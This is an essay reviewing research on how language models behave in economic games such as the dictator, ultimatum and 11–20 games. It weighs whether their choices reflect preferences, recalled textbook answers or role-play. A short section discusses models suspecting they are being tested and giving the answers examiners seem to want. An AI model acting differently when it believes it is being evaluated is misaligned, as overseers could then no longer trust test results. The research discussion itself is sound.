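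The figure of 1.53 is itself hard to believe. Fehr and Schmidt required β to be below 1 because a player with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which they found "very implausible". In the first meta-analysis, no human estimate was above 0.80. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, gave people a chance to show such an extreme aversion. One of their choices was between £20 for the dictator with nothing for the other player, and nothing for both. Anyone with a β above 1 should choose nothing for both, and 2 of 61 people did. Yet eight of the nine models for which Cook and colleagues could estimate β come out above 1, from 1.48 for Phi 4 to 3.68 for OLMo 2. (They could not estimate it for Gemma 3, whose offers never varied.)

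Perhaps these models would destroy money to avoid having more than the other player. The dictator game can't show whether they would, because every offer leaves the total unchanged. Blanco and colleagues designed their own version because the standard game doesn't yield a precise value for β, the measure of aversion to being ahead.

It might seem that the noise term solves this problem, since a strongly averse model should stray from half less often. It doesn't, because the probabilities of the different offers depend on only two quantities:

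(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ.

The first quantity determines how quickly offers become rarer as they fall below half, and the second how quickly they become rarer as they rise above it. The data can determine only these two quantities, but the formula has three unknowns. For Mistral Small 3.1, the published values are a β of 1.53, an α of 2.09 and a λ of 0.29, which make the two quantities about 7 and 18. A β of 0.85, an α of 0.38 and a λ of 0.10 give practically the same quantities, and so practically the same probability for every offer. If α can't be negative, any β from about 0.7 upwards fits as well as the published 1.53.

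The data do show which side of ½ each β lies on. Offers become rarer below half only if 2β − 1 is positive, so β exceeds ½ for every estimated model except Llama 4 Maverick. Both human averages are well below ½, so most of these models still appear more averse to getting ahead than the average person, though the data don't show by how much. Many people also have a β above ½. To match results from the ultimatum game, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have a β of 0.6.

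Cook and colleagues also point to the small values of λ as a sign that preferences rather than noise explain the choices. But many values of λ fit the same data, so the small values don't support that conclusion. The estimates also don't fit every prompt. The published values for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average offer of about 43%, which is close to the 44% the model offered as Player A but far from the 16% it offered to the user.

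Cook (2025), an earlier version of the study from November 2025, concluded that the models' preferences "may not perfectly align with typical human preferences". The 2026 version concludes that they "often align with human behavioral norms". Both can be true, because people consider an even split proper far more often than they make one.

### From one game to another

A preference should show up in more than one game. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, an ultimatum responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). With the published α of 2.09, Mistral Small 3.1 should reject anything under 40%. With an α of 0.38, which fits equally well, it should accept anything above about 22%, and with an α of zero it should accept any positive offer. The ultimatum game would therefore test the formula and show which of these estimates is closest.

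Researchers have used the ultimatum game to estimate both aversions in other models. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo ran 56 versions of the game 100 times each and found that models were more averse than people to being ahead and less averse to being behind. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a Gemma model, which accepted any positive offer and had an aversion to being ahead (β) of about 0.54. These models showed little aversion to being behind, whereas the published values in Cook and colleagues' study are high for both aversions.

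A β of 0.54 also predicts an even split in the dictator game, where Gemma 3 gave nothing. The two tests may have used different versions of Gemma, but the conflict shows that an estimate from one game may poorly predict a model's behaviour in another.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested this directly in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They first put models through 15 standard tests of preferences, most of which, like the dictator game, isolate a single motive. The models then played three games in which motives conflict: a public goods game, a game in which a group has to raise enough money to avert a loss that would hit everyone, and a game in which players draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust. For each game, Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight a model put on its own payoff, other players' payoffs,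 equality and the environment. They also allowed for habits that can look like preferences, such as repeating the last move or failing to plan ahead.

Preferences estimated from the standard tests didn't consistently predict what the models did in the three games, so how a model splits $100 may be a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. But a description fitted to one of the games did help to predict choices in the others. This is among the better evidence that models have preferences of their own, because a memorised answer to one game shouldn't help to predict another. However, Abels and colleagues gave the models personas with 24 different sets of priorities, so the models may have been playing those personas consistently across games rather than expressing their own preferences.

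### Sixty personas

If a preference belongs to the model, it might persist when the model is told to be someone else. Cook and colleagues took 60 personas from NVIDIA's 2025 collection of invented Americans. Each has an age, a job, an education, a home town and a short character description. One is Kayla, a married 54-year-old secretary who mentors younger colleagues and is occasionally competitive. Cook and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models.

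The persona a model was playing and the position of its description explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models. (The Gemma 3 figure is 69% in the study's text but 0.648 in its results table.) Gemma 3 gave nothing by default and gave something once it had a persona, although often still less than the other models. Personas therefore changed Gemma 3's offers most easily, even though its default was the most consistent.

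The other models changed their reasons more than their offers. As Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, Mistral Small 3.1 cited fairness, balance and professional values, and offered 45%. This looks like a disposition that persists when the character changes, which counts against the population reading. If a model were using learned information about people, its offers should have varied more across the 60 characters.

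But these personas include little about money or fairness. Knowing that a real person is a secretary in her fifties might not help much in predicting how much she would give, and Cook and colleagues had no human data to check this. In Horton and colleagues' experiments, a one-sentence instruction to care only about its own payoff made GPT-4o selfish. A biography may not change a model's choices the way a direct instruction does. If so, the even split is a default that most of these models keep until someone tells them what to value.

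### The same payoffs in a currency market

The formula assigns value only to payoffs. If it captures what a model cares about, the story around the payoffs shouldn't change its choices. Cook and colleagues tested this by disguising the dictator game. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer to sell it to a large institution at a discount *p*. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − *p*) × $100,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. Offering a 50% discount is therefore the same as giving away half the pot.

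Both Llama 4 models offered no discount. OLMo 2, which gave about half in the ordinary game, gave less than 10%. Cook and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and concluded that the disguise works at least partly by making the models draw less on their knowledge of dictator and ultimatum games. If so, the even split is partly a response to a famous experiment. The recall-or-role reading is a much stronger version of this idea.

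The disguise changes more than the name of the game. The trader already owns the currency, so there is no windfall to share, and the buyer is an institution rather than a person. The prompt also asks what the trader should do, which makes the model an adviser again. Cook and colleagues chose their stories partly to increase the social distance between the players, which makes people less generous too. Even a person who cares a great deal about equality would be unlikely to sell currency to a bank at half price. The drop is strong evidence against a preference that depends only on payoffs, but weaker evidence that the models had been recalling the experiment, because a preference for sharing windfalls with other people would also produce it.

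The effect also varied between stories. In one, an acquaintance wants to buy yen that the user has brought back from Japan. Phi 4 suggested a discount of about 53%, and making the buyer a best friend barely changed this. Such a discount seems absurd, and Phi 4 may tend to answer "half" whatever the question. In two versions of a story about a landlord who may cut a tenant's rent, Gemma 3 went from giving nothing to suggesting a cut of 12% or 13%, so a disguise can also make a selfish model more generous. Cook and colleagues say finding the disguises took a lot of trial and error. Other rewordings would probably have changed the models' answers less.

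### Steering a model from the inside

Because anyone can download these models, Cook and colleagues could also change a choice without changing the prompt. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the layers' numbers for each prompt. They then took the difference between the two recordings, called a control vector, and added a multiple of it to the numbers in the layers while the model made its choice. A positive multiple pushes the model towards self-interest, and a negative one pushes it towards fairness.

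The vectors came from the currency-trading story. They changed offers only slightly in that story but a good deal in the ordinary dictator game. Positive multiples of the vectors moved offers towards zero, and negative multiples moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 began to share when the multiple was extreme.

This is some of the more interesting evidence that models have preferences of their own. A direction found in one story changed the model's choices in another story that shares few words with it, so the model seems to have a general internal distinction between selfish and fair conduct that can affect its offers. A memorised answer to the dictator game would not obviously produce this result.

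However, the vectors came from sentences describing what kind of agent the model should be, so adding one may amount to giving the model a persona without words. If so, the experiment shows that the model can play fair and selfish roles, which Horton and colleagues' personas had already shown. It doesn't show why the model splits evenly without intervention.

### Patience in a job search

Choosing between money now and money later is a harder test because the model has to take the future into account. Cook and colleagues used a standard problem from labour economics. Each day, an unemployed worker gets a job offer at some wage. The worker can accept it and earn that wage every day from then on, or decline it, collect a benefit for the day and wait for tomorrow's offer. Each day there is also a small chance that the game ends.

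The lowest wage a worker will accept shows how patient they are. Suppose a worker gets a benefit of $50 a day while unemployed, each offer is $100 or $200 a day with equal probability, and there is no chance that everything ends. The worker values a dollar tomorrow at δ dollars today, so taking $100 forever is worth 100/(1 − δ). Holding out for $200 is worth more only if δ is above ½, so a worker who turns down $100 must have a δ above ½.

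Cook and colleagues inferred a δ only when a model's answers passed several checks. The model had to switch from mostly declining to mostly accepting as the wage rose, with errors in fewer than half the cases on either side of the switch, and the switching point had to be sensible for some value of δ. The larger models did better. Gemma 3 showed a proper switching point almost every time, while Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted nearly any job. Almost every model sometimes took a job that paid less than the benefit, which no degree of impatience can justify.

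When Cook and colleagues could infer a model's daily discount factor, δ, it averaged between about 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. A model with a δ of 0.5 would value $100 tomorrow at only $50 today, making it far more impatient than people usually are. Cook and colleagues had expected some impatience because developers train assistants to satisfy the user quickly.

The estimates were also unstable. For most models, δ typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 around its average, even with the same wording. δ also depended on things that shouldn't affect patience. Gemma 3's δ was about 0.26 lower when the benefit was higher than the average wage on offer. When the problem was about a job rather than the sale of a financial asset, Mistral Small 3.1 seemed more patient by 0.46 and Phi 4 less patient by 0.38. Personas explained almost none of the variation in δ, even for Gemma 3. Control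 vectors could make Phi 4 more or less patient but had no effect on Gemma 3.

These results are evidence against a fixed degree of patience in these models, but they do less to weaken the evidence on sharing. Splitting a pot takes no calculation, whereas a model that makes arithmetic errors in the job search will look as if its patience has changed. Small models do make such errors. But if arithmetic were the whole problem, the versions of Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning should have been more consistent than the ordinary version, and they were less consistent.

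## The case that the answers are recalled or acted

A model that splits $100 evenly in the dictator game might have recognised the game and repeated something it has read, or it might be playing a character who would share. It could do either without having learned how people behave and without valuing fairness, so a researcher would learn little from the split about any human group or about what the model would do in another setting.

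Recall is difficult to study in the dictator game because the game is so famous. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) instead chose the 11–20 game, a lesser-known game that calls for the same kind of thinking as the famous beauty contest. In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Manning and Horton later used the 11–20 game to calibrate their simulated agents.

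### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game in which players receive the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The bonus costs the other player nothing, so generosity has little to do with the choice.

No single number is the right answer for both players, because each would rather undercut the other. The textbook solution is to choose at random, with probabilities that make every number a player might choose equally profitable on average. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays an average of 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other player asks for 20, so the two requests pay the same only if that probability is 5%. Repeating the calculation for 18, 17 and so on gives the equilibrium column in the table. The last column shows what each request would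 have earned on average against the 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who took part in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment.

| Request | Equilibrium | Students | Average winnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

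Almost three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and most of them explained the choice as one, two or three steps down from 20. The most popular request, 17, was also the most profitable.

In early 2024, Gao and colleagues gave the game 1,000 times each to eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and four versions of Llama. None of them matched the students. GPT-4 requested 19 every time, and Claude 3 Sonnet requested 20 almost every time. GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range, but often because it had misread the rules. It justified requests of 12, 15 and 16 as the way to win the most money. Both Claude models sometimes wrote that requesting one shekel more than the other player would earn the bonus.

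GPT-4's answer of 19 repeated neither the equilibrium nor the students' choices. It was also a poor answer, since it would have earned barely more than the 20 shekels a player is guaranteed by asking for 20. The answer changed with the language, and in Chinese GPT-4 asked for 20 almost every time. Claude 3 Sonnet went from 20 in April 2024 to 19 in October, although Gao and colleagues used the same dated version of the model. A settled preference or line of reasoning should have produced the same answer in both languages and on both dates.

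To check for recall, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to state the rules of the two games. The models stated the beauty contest's rules correctly 75% to 100% of the time, but almost never those of the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Gao and colleagues suspect that some of that apparent skill is memory, which would explain why the models didn't show it in the 11–20 game.

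That is plausible, but the comparison covers only two games, which differ in more than how well known they are. The beauty contest has a single equilibrium number, zero, which a model can approach by repeatedly taking two-thirds, whereas in the 11–20 game step-by-step reasoning eventually returns to where it started. A model may also have learned something about how people play a game even if it can't recite the rules.

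Gao and colleagues also tested models that did have the answers. GPT-4's choices were much closer to the students' when it had access to Arad and Rubinstein's article, though a clear difference remained. When they trained GPT-4o on 108 answers with the same distribution as the students', its answers became statistically indistinguishable from the originals. A close match with published data is therefore weak evidence of simulation if the model could have seen the data. Horton and colleagues reply that their models can't have been reciting because the models' default choices didn't match the published data, but this answers the objection only where the match is poor.

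### Newer models can work out the steps

The confusion about the rules was probably a weakness of early 2024 models. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested four newer models on an altered game. Players ask for 50 to 70 and earn 24 extra for asking for two less than the other player, or 8 extra for asking for one less. A model that follows a remembered rule to "ask for one less" now earns less than it could. Against an opponent who asks for 70, asking for 69 earns 77, while asking for 68 earns 92.

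The prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons, from not at all to nine steps. DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B gave the exact right reply in about 90% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 49%, but it was within one step in 99%, and its misses usually came from stopping one step short. Zhang and Sarkar also invented a five-player version in which the right number jumps up as well as down as the opponents think further ahead, so a model can't succeed just by counting down. The models were right in 41% to 87% of those trials.

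Memory can't account for these results. However, the prompt told the models how far ahead the other player would think, which is the one thing a player in the original game has to guess. When the models had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past choices, they still did well in the altered 11–20 game but were right less than 3% of the time in a bargaining game. The experiment also doesn't show what the models would ask for by default.

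A model that can calculate can still recite a remembered answer when a game looks familiar. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2026 study by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the usual strategy after the payoffs changed and a different one became correct. This is more direct evidence of recall than a failure in an obscure game, because the models gave the old answer where it no longer fit.

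The dictator game requires no such calculation. If a model recalls anything when playing it, it presumably recalls descriptions of what people do or approve of. The question is whether such descriptions can determine its choices.

### Copying what people are said to prefer

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In half of the sessions, they told GPT-4o or Qwen 2.5 72B that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. In the other half, they swapped the currencies. They then asked the model for its own preference between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

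When the sure amount was 10, following the crowd cost nothing, and in 37.5% of sessions the model took the sure amount only if it was in the popular currency. When the sure amount was only 5, the model still did this in 17.0% of sessions.

Those 17% are hard to explain by any sensible preference. The lottery always pays 10 units of one currency or the other, so it beats 5 Tenits unless a Tana is worth less than half a Tenit, and nothing in the prompt suggested that. Someone who prefers 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas only has to value a Tana slightly less than a Tenit. The models seem to have picked up which currency was popular, but not how much more people valued it.

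A second experiment supports this interpretation. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anybody would if they valued a Tenit and a Tana equally. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in every session GPT-4o interpreted the report in its explanations as a sign that people like Tenits. In a third experiment, the models became more or less averse to losses depending on how people had supposedly behaved, and the number of people in the report, 43 or 10,583, made no difference.

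The final experiment used real research on loss aversion. Without any text to read, GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. This ratio rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a study that estimated the human ratio at 1.96, but was 1.04 after it read the abstract of one that estimated 1.07. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers about human bias could become self-fulfilling in this way. But they had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may just have been following that instruction.

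In all of these experiments, the models copied choices shown in the prompt. That doesn't establish that they also copy the human choices described in their training text, although it would be unsurprising if they did. The models also had no reason of their own to favour either of two fictional currencies, so the experiments only show how they respond to a crowd when money is the only reason to depart from it. They copied less than half as often when copying halved their payoff.

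### A classical answer without the human correction

If models mostly reproduced textbook solutions, their mistakes would follow a pattern. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes one in two lines:

human choice = classical answer + δ

model's choice = classical answer

The classical answer is what standard game theory prescribes. The correction, δ, is everything people add because they can't or don't do the full calculation, such as following a rule of thumb or reacting to how the choice is framed. Teo argues that a model skips the calculation that people struggle with, because the solution was in its training data, and that asking it to be loss-averse or fair-minded only makes it retrieve examples of people who were. Models that reason at length before answering do calculate, but Teo expects their errors to depend on computing budgets and prompt length rather than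 on human limits of memory and attention.

The proposal fits the beauty contest fairly well. People guess about 37 on average, while models guessed about 18 in one comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues, which Teo cites. The models' guess is closer to the equilibrium of zero.

It works badly for sharing. The classical answer in the dictator game is to give nothing. People in Engel's data gave 28% on average, so their δ is 28, but a model that gives half has a δ of 50. The second equation requires models to give nothing, but of those that Cook and colleagues tested, only Gemma 3 did so in all three versions of the game. In one study that Teo surveys, GPT-3.5 was fairer than people in the dictator game. It also cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where people cooperated 37% of the time and the classical answer is never to cooperate. If post-training adds a correction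 of its own, as Teo could argue, then something other than the textbook is producing the even splits.

Teo names two results that would refute the proposal. One is a model that departs from the classical answer in a well-known game, in a human way, without any invitation in the prompt. "In a human way" means passing four tests:

- The departure varies with features of the situation, such as the stakes and whether the other player is identifiable.
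- It leans in the direction that some human motive predicts.
- In repeated games, it depends on the player's own previous move.
- It stays about the same across at least five rewordings of the game.

The other is a model that departs from the classical answer the way people do, in a game whose solution appears nowhere in its training text. Teo wants researchers to search the main public training datasets for the game beforehand, so that nobody can dismiss the result.

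These conditions make the proposal harder to refute than the equations alone would. A model that gives half every time breaks the second equation, but it doesn't refute the proposal unless its giving also varies as people's does. It might be fairer to say that models lack the human correction, and that some have a different one.

Teo's follow-up, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), provides better evidence of recall. In it, versions of Qwen 2.5 with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters played a ten-round public goods game. People start by contributing about half of their 20 tokens and then contribute about 0.9 fewer each round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every size.

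Teo then varied whether the game had a known end. The 32-billion-parameter aligned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the game might go on indefinitely. Game theory recommends this because nobody can retaliate against a player who holds back in a known last round. But when Teo told the model that it had reached the last round, it went on contributing as before at every temperature but one. The model had apparently learned that people cooperate in open-ended games but had not worked out why. Teo points out that stronger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round, so this kind of recall may be typical of small models.

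### Playing a character

Recall explains too little of the sharing. A model could also share because the character it is playing would share, even if it has never read about the dictator game.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the standard account of how a chatbot plays a character. A base model continues documents. To turn it into a chatbot, a developer puts a hidden introduction before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say next. The conversation becomes part of the document, so a user can gradually turn the assistant into a different character, as users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in February 2023 when they got it to produce threats and declarations of love.

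Many possible characters fit the beginning of a conversation, and each new sentence rules some of them out. The model doesn't choose one at the start and stick to it. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object before answering, but a chatbot only has to keep its answers consistent with one another. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

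On this account, the characters can at least appear to have beliefs and preferences, but the system that produces them has none. Shanahan and colleagues write that it is "role-play all the way down", so an assistant has no real personality that a user could uncover by provoking it into being rude.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating an answer many times to tell whether the model is playing a character who is making things up, whose answers will vary, or one with a settled belief, whose answers will hardly vary. By that standard, 96 even splits in 100 runs of the dictator game mean that nearly all the characters the model could still be playing agree about sharing. The runs don't show whether a different set of characters would also agree.

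Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models. They say that the effect of post-training is unclear, and that the distinction between the system and its characters may start to break down. One could extend the account by treating post-training as selecting one of the many characters the base model can produce and making it the default. Developers want that character to be friendly, helpful and polite, and someone like that would probably split $100 evenly. This explains the even splits without assuming that the model recalls an experiment. It explains less well why Gemma 3, which presumably went through similar training, kept everything.

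### Is a permanent role a preference?

If the same character appears in nearly every conversation and always shares, it isn't obvious what it would mean to say that the model doesn't really prefer sharing.

One view is that there is no meaningful difference between acting out a preference and having one. If a preference is a stable pattern in choices, the assistant character has one, and it is the only character users meet. Even Shanahan and colleagues accept that when an agent can send emails or spend money, the difference between acting for itself and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot". If an assistant gives away too much in a negotiation, its user loses the same amount either way.

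Others would answer that changing the character would distinguish acted choices from the model's own preferences. Acted choices should change along with the character's other traits. If a long conversation about ruthless traders leads the assistant to act like one, it should start to keep more money for itself as its tone and opinions change, even if nobody has mentioned how to divide money. A preference of the underlying model should instead affect its choices in every role, including roles the preference doesn't suit.

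Existing results give some support to each prediction. In Cook and colleagues' study, sixty biographies barely changed most models' offers, which looks like evidence of a preference underneath the role. But a single sentence was enough to make GPT-4o selfish. When Horton and colleagues gave DeepSeek and Llama a role that cared only about fairness, the models refused to leave both players with nothing. They may have kept some concern for the total payoff underneath the role, or they may have acted as most of us imagine a fair person would, since no human dictator chose that option either.

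The second answer is more useful to researchers because it leads to experiments. The first is usually enough for an assistant's owner, but anyone who wants to predict the model's choices under an unfamiliar prompt needs to know how much of its generosity would disappear if it stopped playing the character.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may also treat the game as a test and give the answers the examiner seems to want. In safety tests, recent models sometimes write that the situation may be a test, though this doesn't show that they would do so in an economic game. But a dictator game may be easy to recognise as a test, since few users ask an assistant to share imaginary money with an anonymous stranger.

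Recognition matters only if it changes the model's choice. Gao and colleagues found signs that models use cues about the expected answer. When they added three sample answers to the 11–20 prompt, the models' requests generally clustered around the samples, whether these were common human choices such as 18 or rare ones such as 12. The researchers compare this to the demand effect in human experiments, where participants guess what the experimenter wants and provide it. But models also copy examples when they treat them as instructions, so the result could occur without any suspicion of a test.

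People playing the dictator game also know that they are in an experiment, and some of them probably give more because of it. A model that shares because it thinks it is being tested could therefore behave like people in the laboratory but poorly predict how people, or the model itself, would behave elsewhere. Disguising the game, as Cook and colleagues did with their currency market, makes the model less likely to recognise it but also changes the social situation. Researchers could instead keep the prompt fixed and compare the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with the runs in which it doesn't. If the even splits were concentrated in the runs that mention a test, that would support the view that the model is acting, though a model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

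## Does the spread of answers look like a population?

If each run of the dictator game is a draw from a human population, the answers from a hundred runs should be spread like those of a hundred people. As in Engel's data, there should be a large cluster of selfish answers, a smaller cluster of equal splits and a scatter of other answers.

A model's average answer can match the human average even if its answers aren't spread out the way people's are. An example with invented numbers shows how to measure the difference in spread. Ten people each divide $100 once, and three models each divide it ten times.

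| Who divides the money | Amounts given | Average | Distance from the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50, 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Model A | 30 every time | 30 | 26 |
| Model B | 20, 25, 25, 30, 30, 30, 30, 35, 35, 40 | 30 | 22 |
| Model C | 0 four times, 50 six times | 30 | 8 |

The distance, called the Wasserstein distance, is the average gap between the model's answers and the human ones when each set of ten is sorted and the lowest is paired with the lowest, and so on. Model A always gives the average amount, which none of the ten people gave. Model B's answers vary, but it is hardly closer to the human answers because it never keeps everything. Model C gives only two different answers but comes much closer, because they form a selfish cluster and a fair one of about the right size.

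### Why a higher temperature doesn't add people

Raising the temperature turns a model like A into something like B. At temperature *T*, the probability of an answer is proportional to *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *p* is its probability at temperature 1. Suppose a model answers "50" with probability 90%, "40" with 8% and "0" with 2% at temperature 1. These become 69%, 21% and 10% at temperature 2, and 48%, 30% and 22% at temperature 5.

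Raising the temperature makes rarer answers more common, but it never changes which answers are more common than others. A model that prefers to give half will therefore not give nothing more often than half at any temperature. In Engel's data, giving nothing is about twice as common as giving half, so no temperature can make this model's answers match the data. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is less constrained, because random differences in the reasoning can lead to different choices, but nothing pushes those choices towards human proportions.

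People are also fairly consistent from one decision to the next. Someone who keeps the whole $100 today will probably be ungenerous tomorrow, whereas a model's choice in one run doesn't affect its choice in the next.

### A Turing test for choices

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who had played the same games on a teaching platform. The models played the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, a five-round prisoner's dilemma, and a game of opening boxes that may contain a bomb. They played each role in 30 separate sessions.

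To score a model, the researchers drew one of its choices and one human choice at random, and the choice more common among people won. They counted a model as human-like if its choices won at least as often as another person's would. When both choices come from people, each wins about 40% of the time and the rest are ties. On average across the games, GPT-4 passed, with 45% wins and 31% losses, while GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, with 30% wins and 45% losses.

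This is the kind of score Liang warns about, since a model can pass without varying its answers. As proposer in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered half in every session. Half was also the most common human offer, so GPT-4 won 66% of the comparisons and tied the rest. Mei and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. They add that an examiner who also knew how the model usually answers would identify a model that always gave the most common answer as the machine.

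The prisoner's dilemma shows the same weakness in the opposite direction. GPT-4 cooperated in about 92% of first rounds, while 55% of people defected, so it won fewer than 4% of the comparisons. A model that always defected would never have lost a comparison, even though 45% of people cooperated.

The distributions are more informative than the scores. The distribution of people's choices usually had several peaks, and the models' choices covered only some of them. As dictator, GPT-4 split the money evenly every time. As the first player in the trust game, it generally sent half, whereas people tended towards one extreme or the other. Many people gave nothing as dictator, returned nothing in the trust game or contributed nothing to the public good, but neither model ever did.

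GPT-4's answers had two peaks in one role, the responder in the ultimatum game. It most often said it would accept as little as $1, but in a second cluster of sessions its minimum was $50. The proportions didn't match those of a human population, since fewer than a fifth of people would accept $1.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, repeated the test on models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, running each game 50 times. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's distribution of choices and people's. Llama 3.1 405B won 46% of its pairwise comparisons, the most of the five flagship models, but its distribution was the second furthest from people's. No model's distribution was close to people's, but the closest was that of a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that had failed the earlier test. It probably came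 closest because its answers varied more than the other models' did.

### One subject or a whole population?

Mei and colleagues don't count the narrow spread as a failure, because the human data vary between people, while GPT-4's data come from one chatbot answering repeatedly, as one person might. This is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that each run is a new person. It is also hard to check whether GPT-4 varies as much as an individual does, because we would need to know how one person's choices vary over 30 sessions, and the human data contain mostly one choice per person.

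Liang places this description of GPT-4 under the first of her three possibilities, that a model is a single representative person. She uses the same results to argue against the second, that it is a whole population. The models' answers vary much less than people's, and their distribution usually has one peak, while the distribution of people's answers has several.

One explanation Liang considers is that models misrepresent how people's answers are distributed. Her example is an experiment by Aher and colleagues, who asked models to predict how a group of people would answer ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. The predicted answers were too accurate. In one case, the model predicted that most of the group would get all ten right. Liang suspects that post-training causes both this excess accuracy and the models' generosity, because it rewards honest and helpful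 answers.

Liang has a deeper doubt that would remain even if the distributions matched. An economic theory's predictions follow from its assumptions, so its predictions in one setting constrain what it can predict in another. Nothing guarantees this for a language model. It may have learned a general representation of what people are like, which would keep its answers humanlike in unfamiliar settings, but Liang wants evidence of that before anyone relies on it. Manning and Horton's success in new games partly answers her doubt, though they had fitted their agents' mixture weights to human data.

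The question also affects how researchers should count their data. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that treating repeated runs as separate participants inflates the sample size and makes the results look more precise than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the statistical term for this mistake, pseudoreplication. A thousand runs of GPT-4 measure GPT-4's average very precisely, but the sample still contains only one model. The small margin of error around that average does not show how well it would match a thousand people.

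### Cooperation in 121 games

The best evidence that a model can reproduce the proportions of human choices without personas comes from games with only two options. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) tested three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on 121 games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played in 2014.

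In each game, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets *S* points and the defector gets *T*. The games differ in *S*, which runs from 0 to 10, and *T*, which runs from 5 to 15. Some combinations of *S* and *T* make a prisoner's dilemma, while others make cooperation the best move whatever the other player does.

The original experimenters had sorted the human players into five types according to their choices across games.

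| Type | Share of people | When they cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | *T* is below 10, so the best possible result comes from cooperating |
| Pessimist | 21% | *S* is above 5, so the worst possible result comes from defecting |
| Envious | 30% | *S* is at least *T*, so cooperating can't leave them behind |
| Trustful | 17% | Always |
| Undefined | 12% | At random |

These types imply a cooperation rate for every game. When *S* is 6 and *T* is 8, the optimists, pessimists and trustful players cooperate, along with about half of the undefined group, for a rate of 64%. In a prisoner's dilemma where *S* is 3 and *T* is 12, only the trustful players and half of the undefined group cooperate, for a rate of 23%.

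Each model played each of the 121 games 20 times. Llama's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's and 0.78 with the rates that equilibrium theory predicts. Qwen's rates correlated more strongly with the equilibrium rates (0.93) than with people's (0.79). Mistral matched neither well. It cooperated 72% of the time overall, against 48% for people and 40% for Llama, and its pattern looked most like the optimists'.

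Players in that game have only two choices, so the share who cooperate gives the entire distribution of choices. This makes Llama's result more impressive than matching an average in the dictator game. But a cooperation rate of 64% could come from people who follow different rules or from a single player who cooperates 64% of the time. Telling which requires following each player from game to game, as the original experimenters did. Llama's runs were unconnected, so we can't tell from them whether it has anything like the five types.

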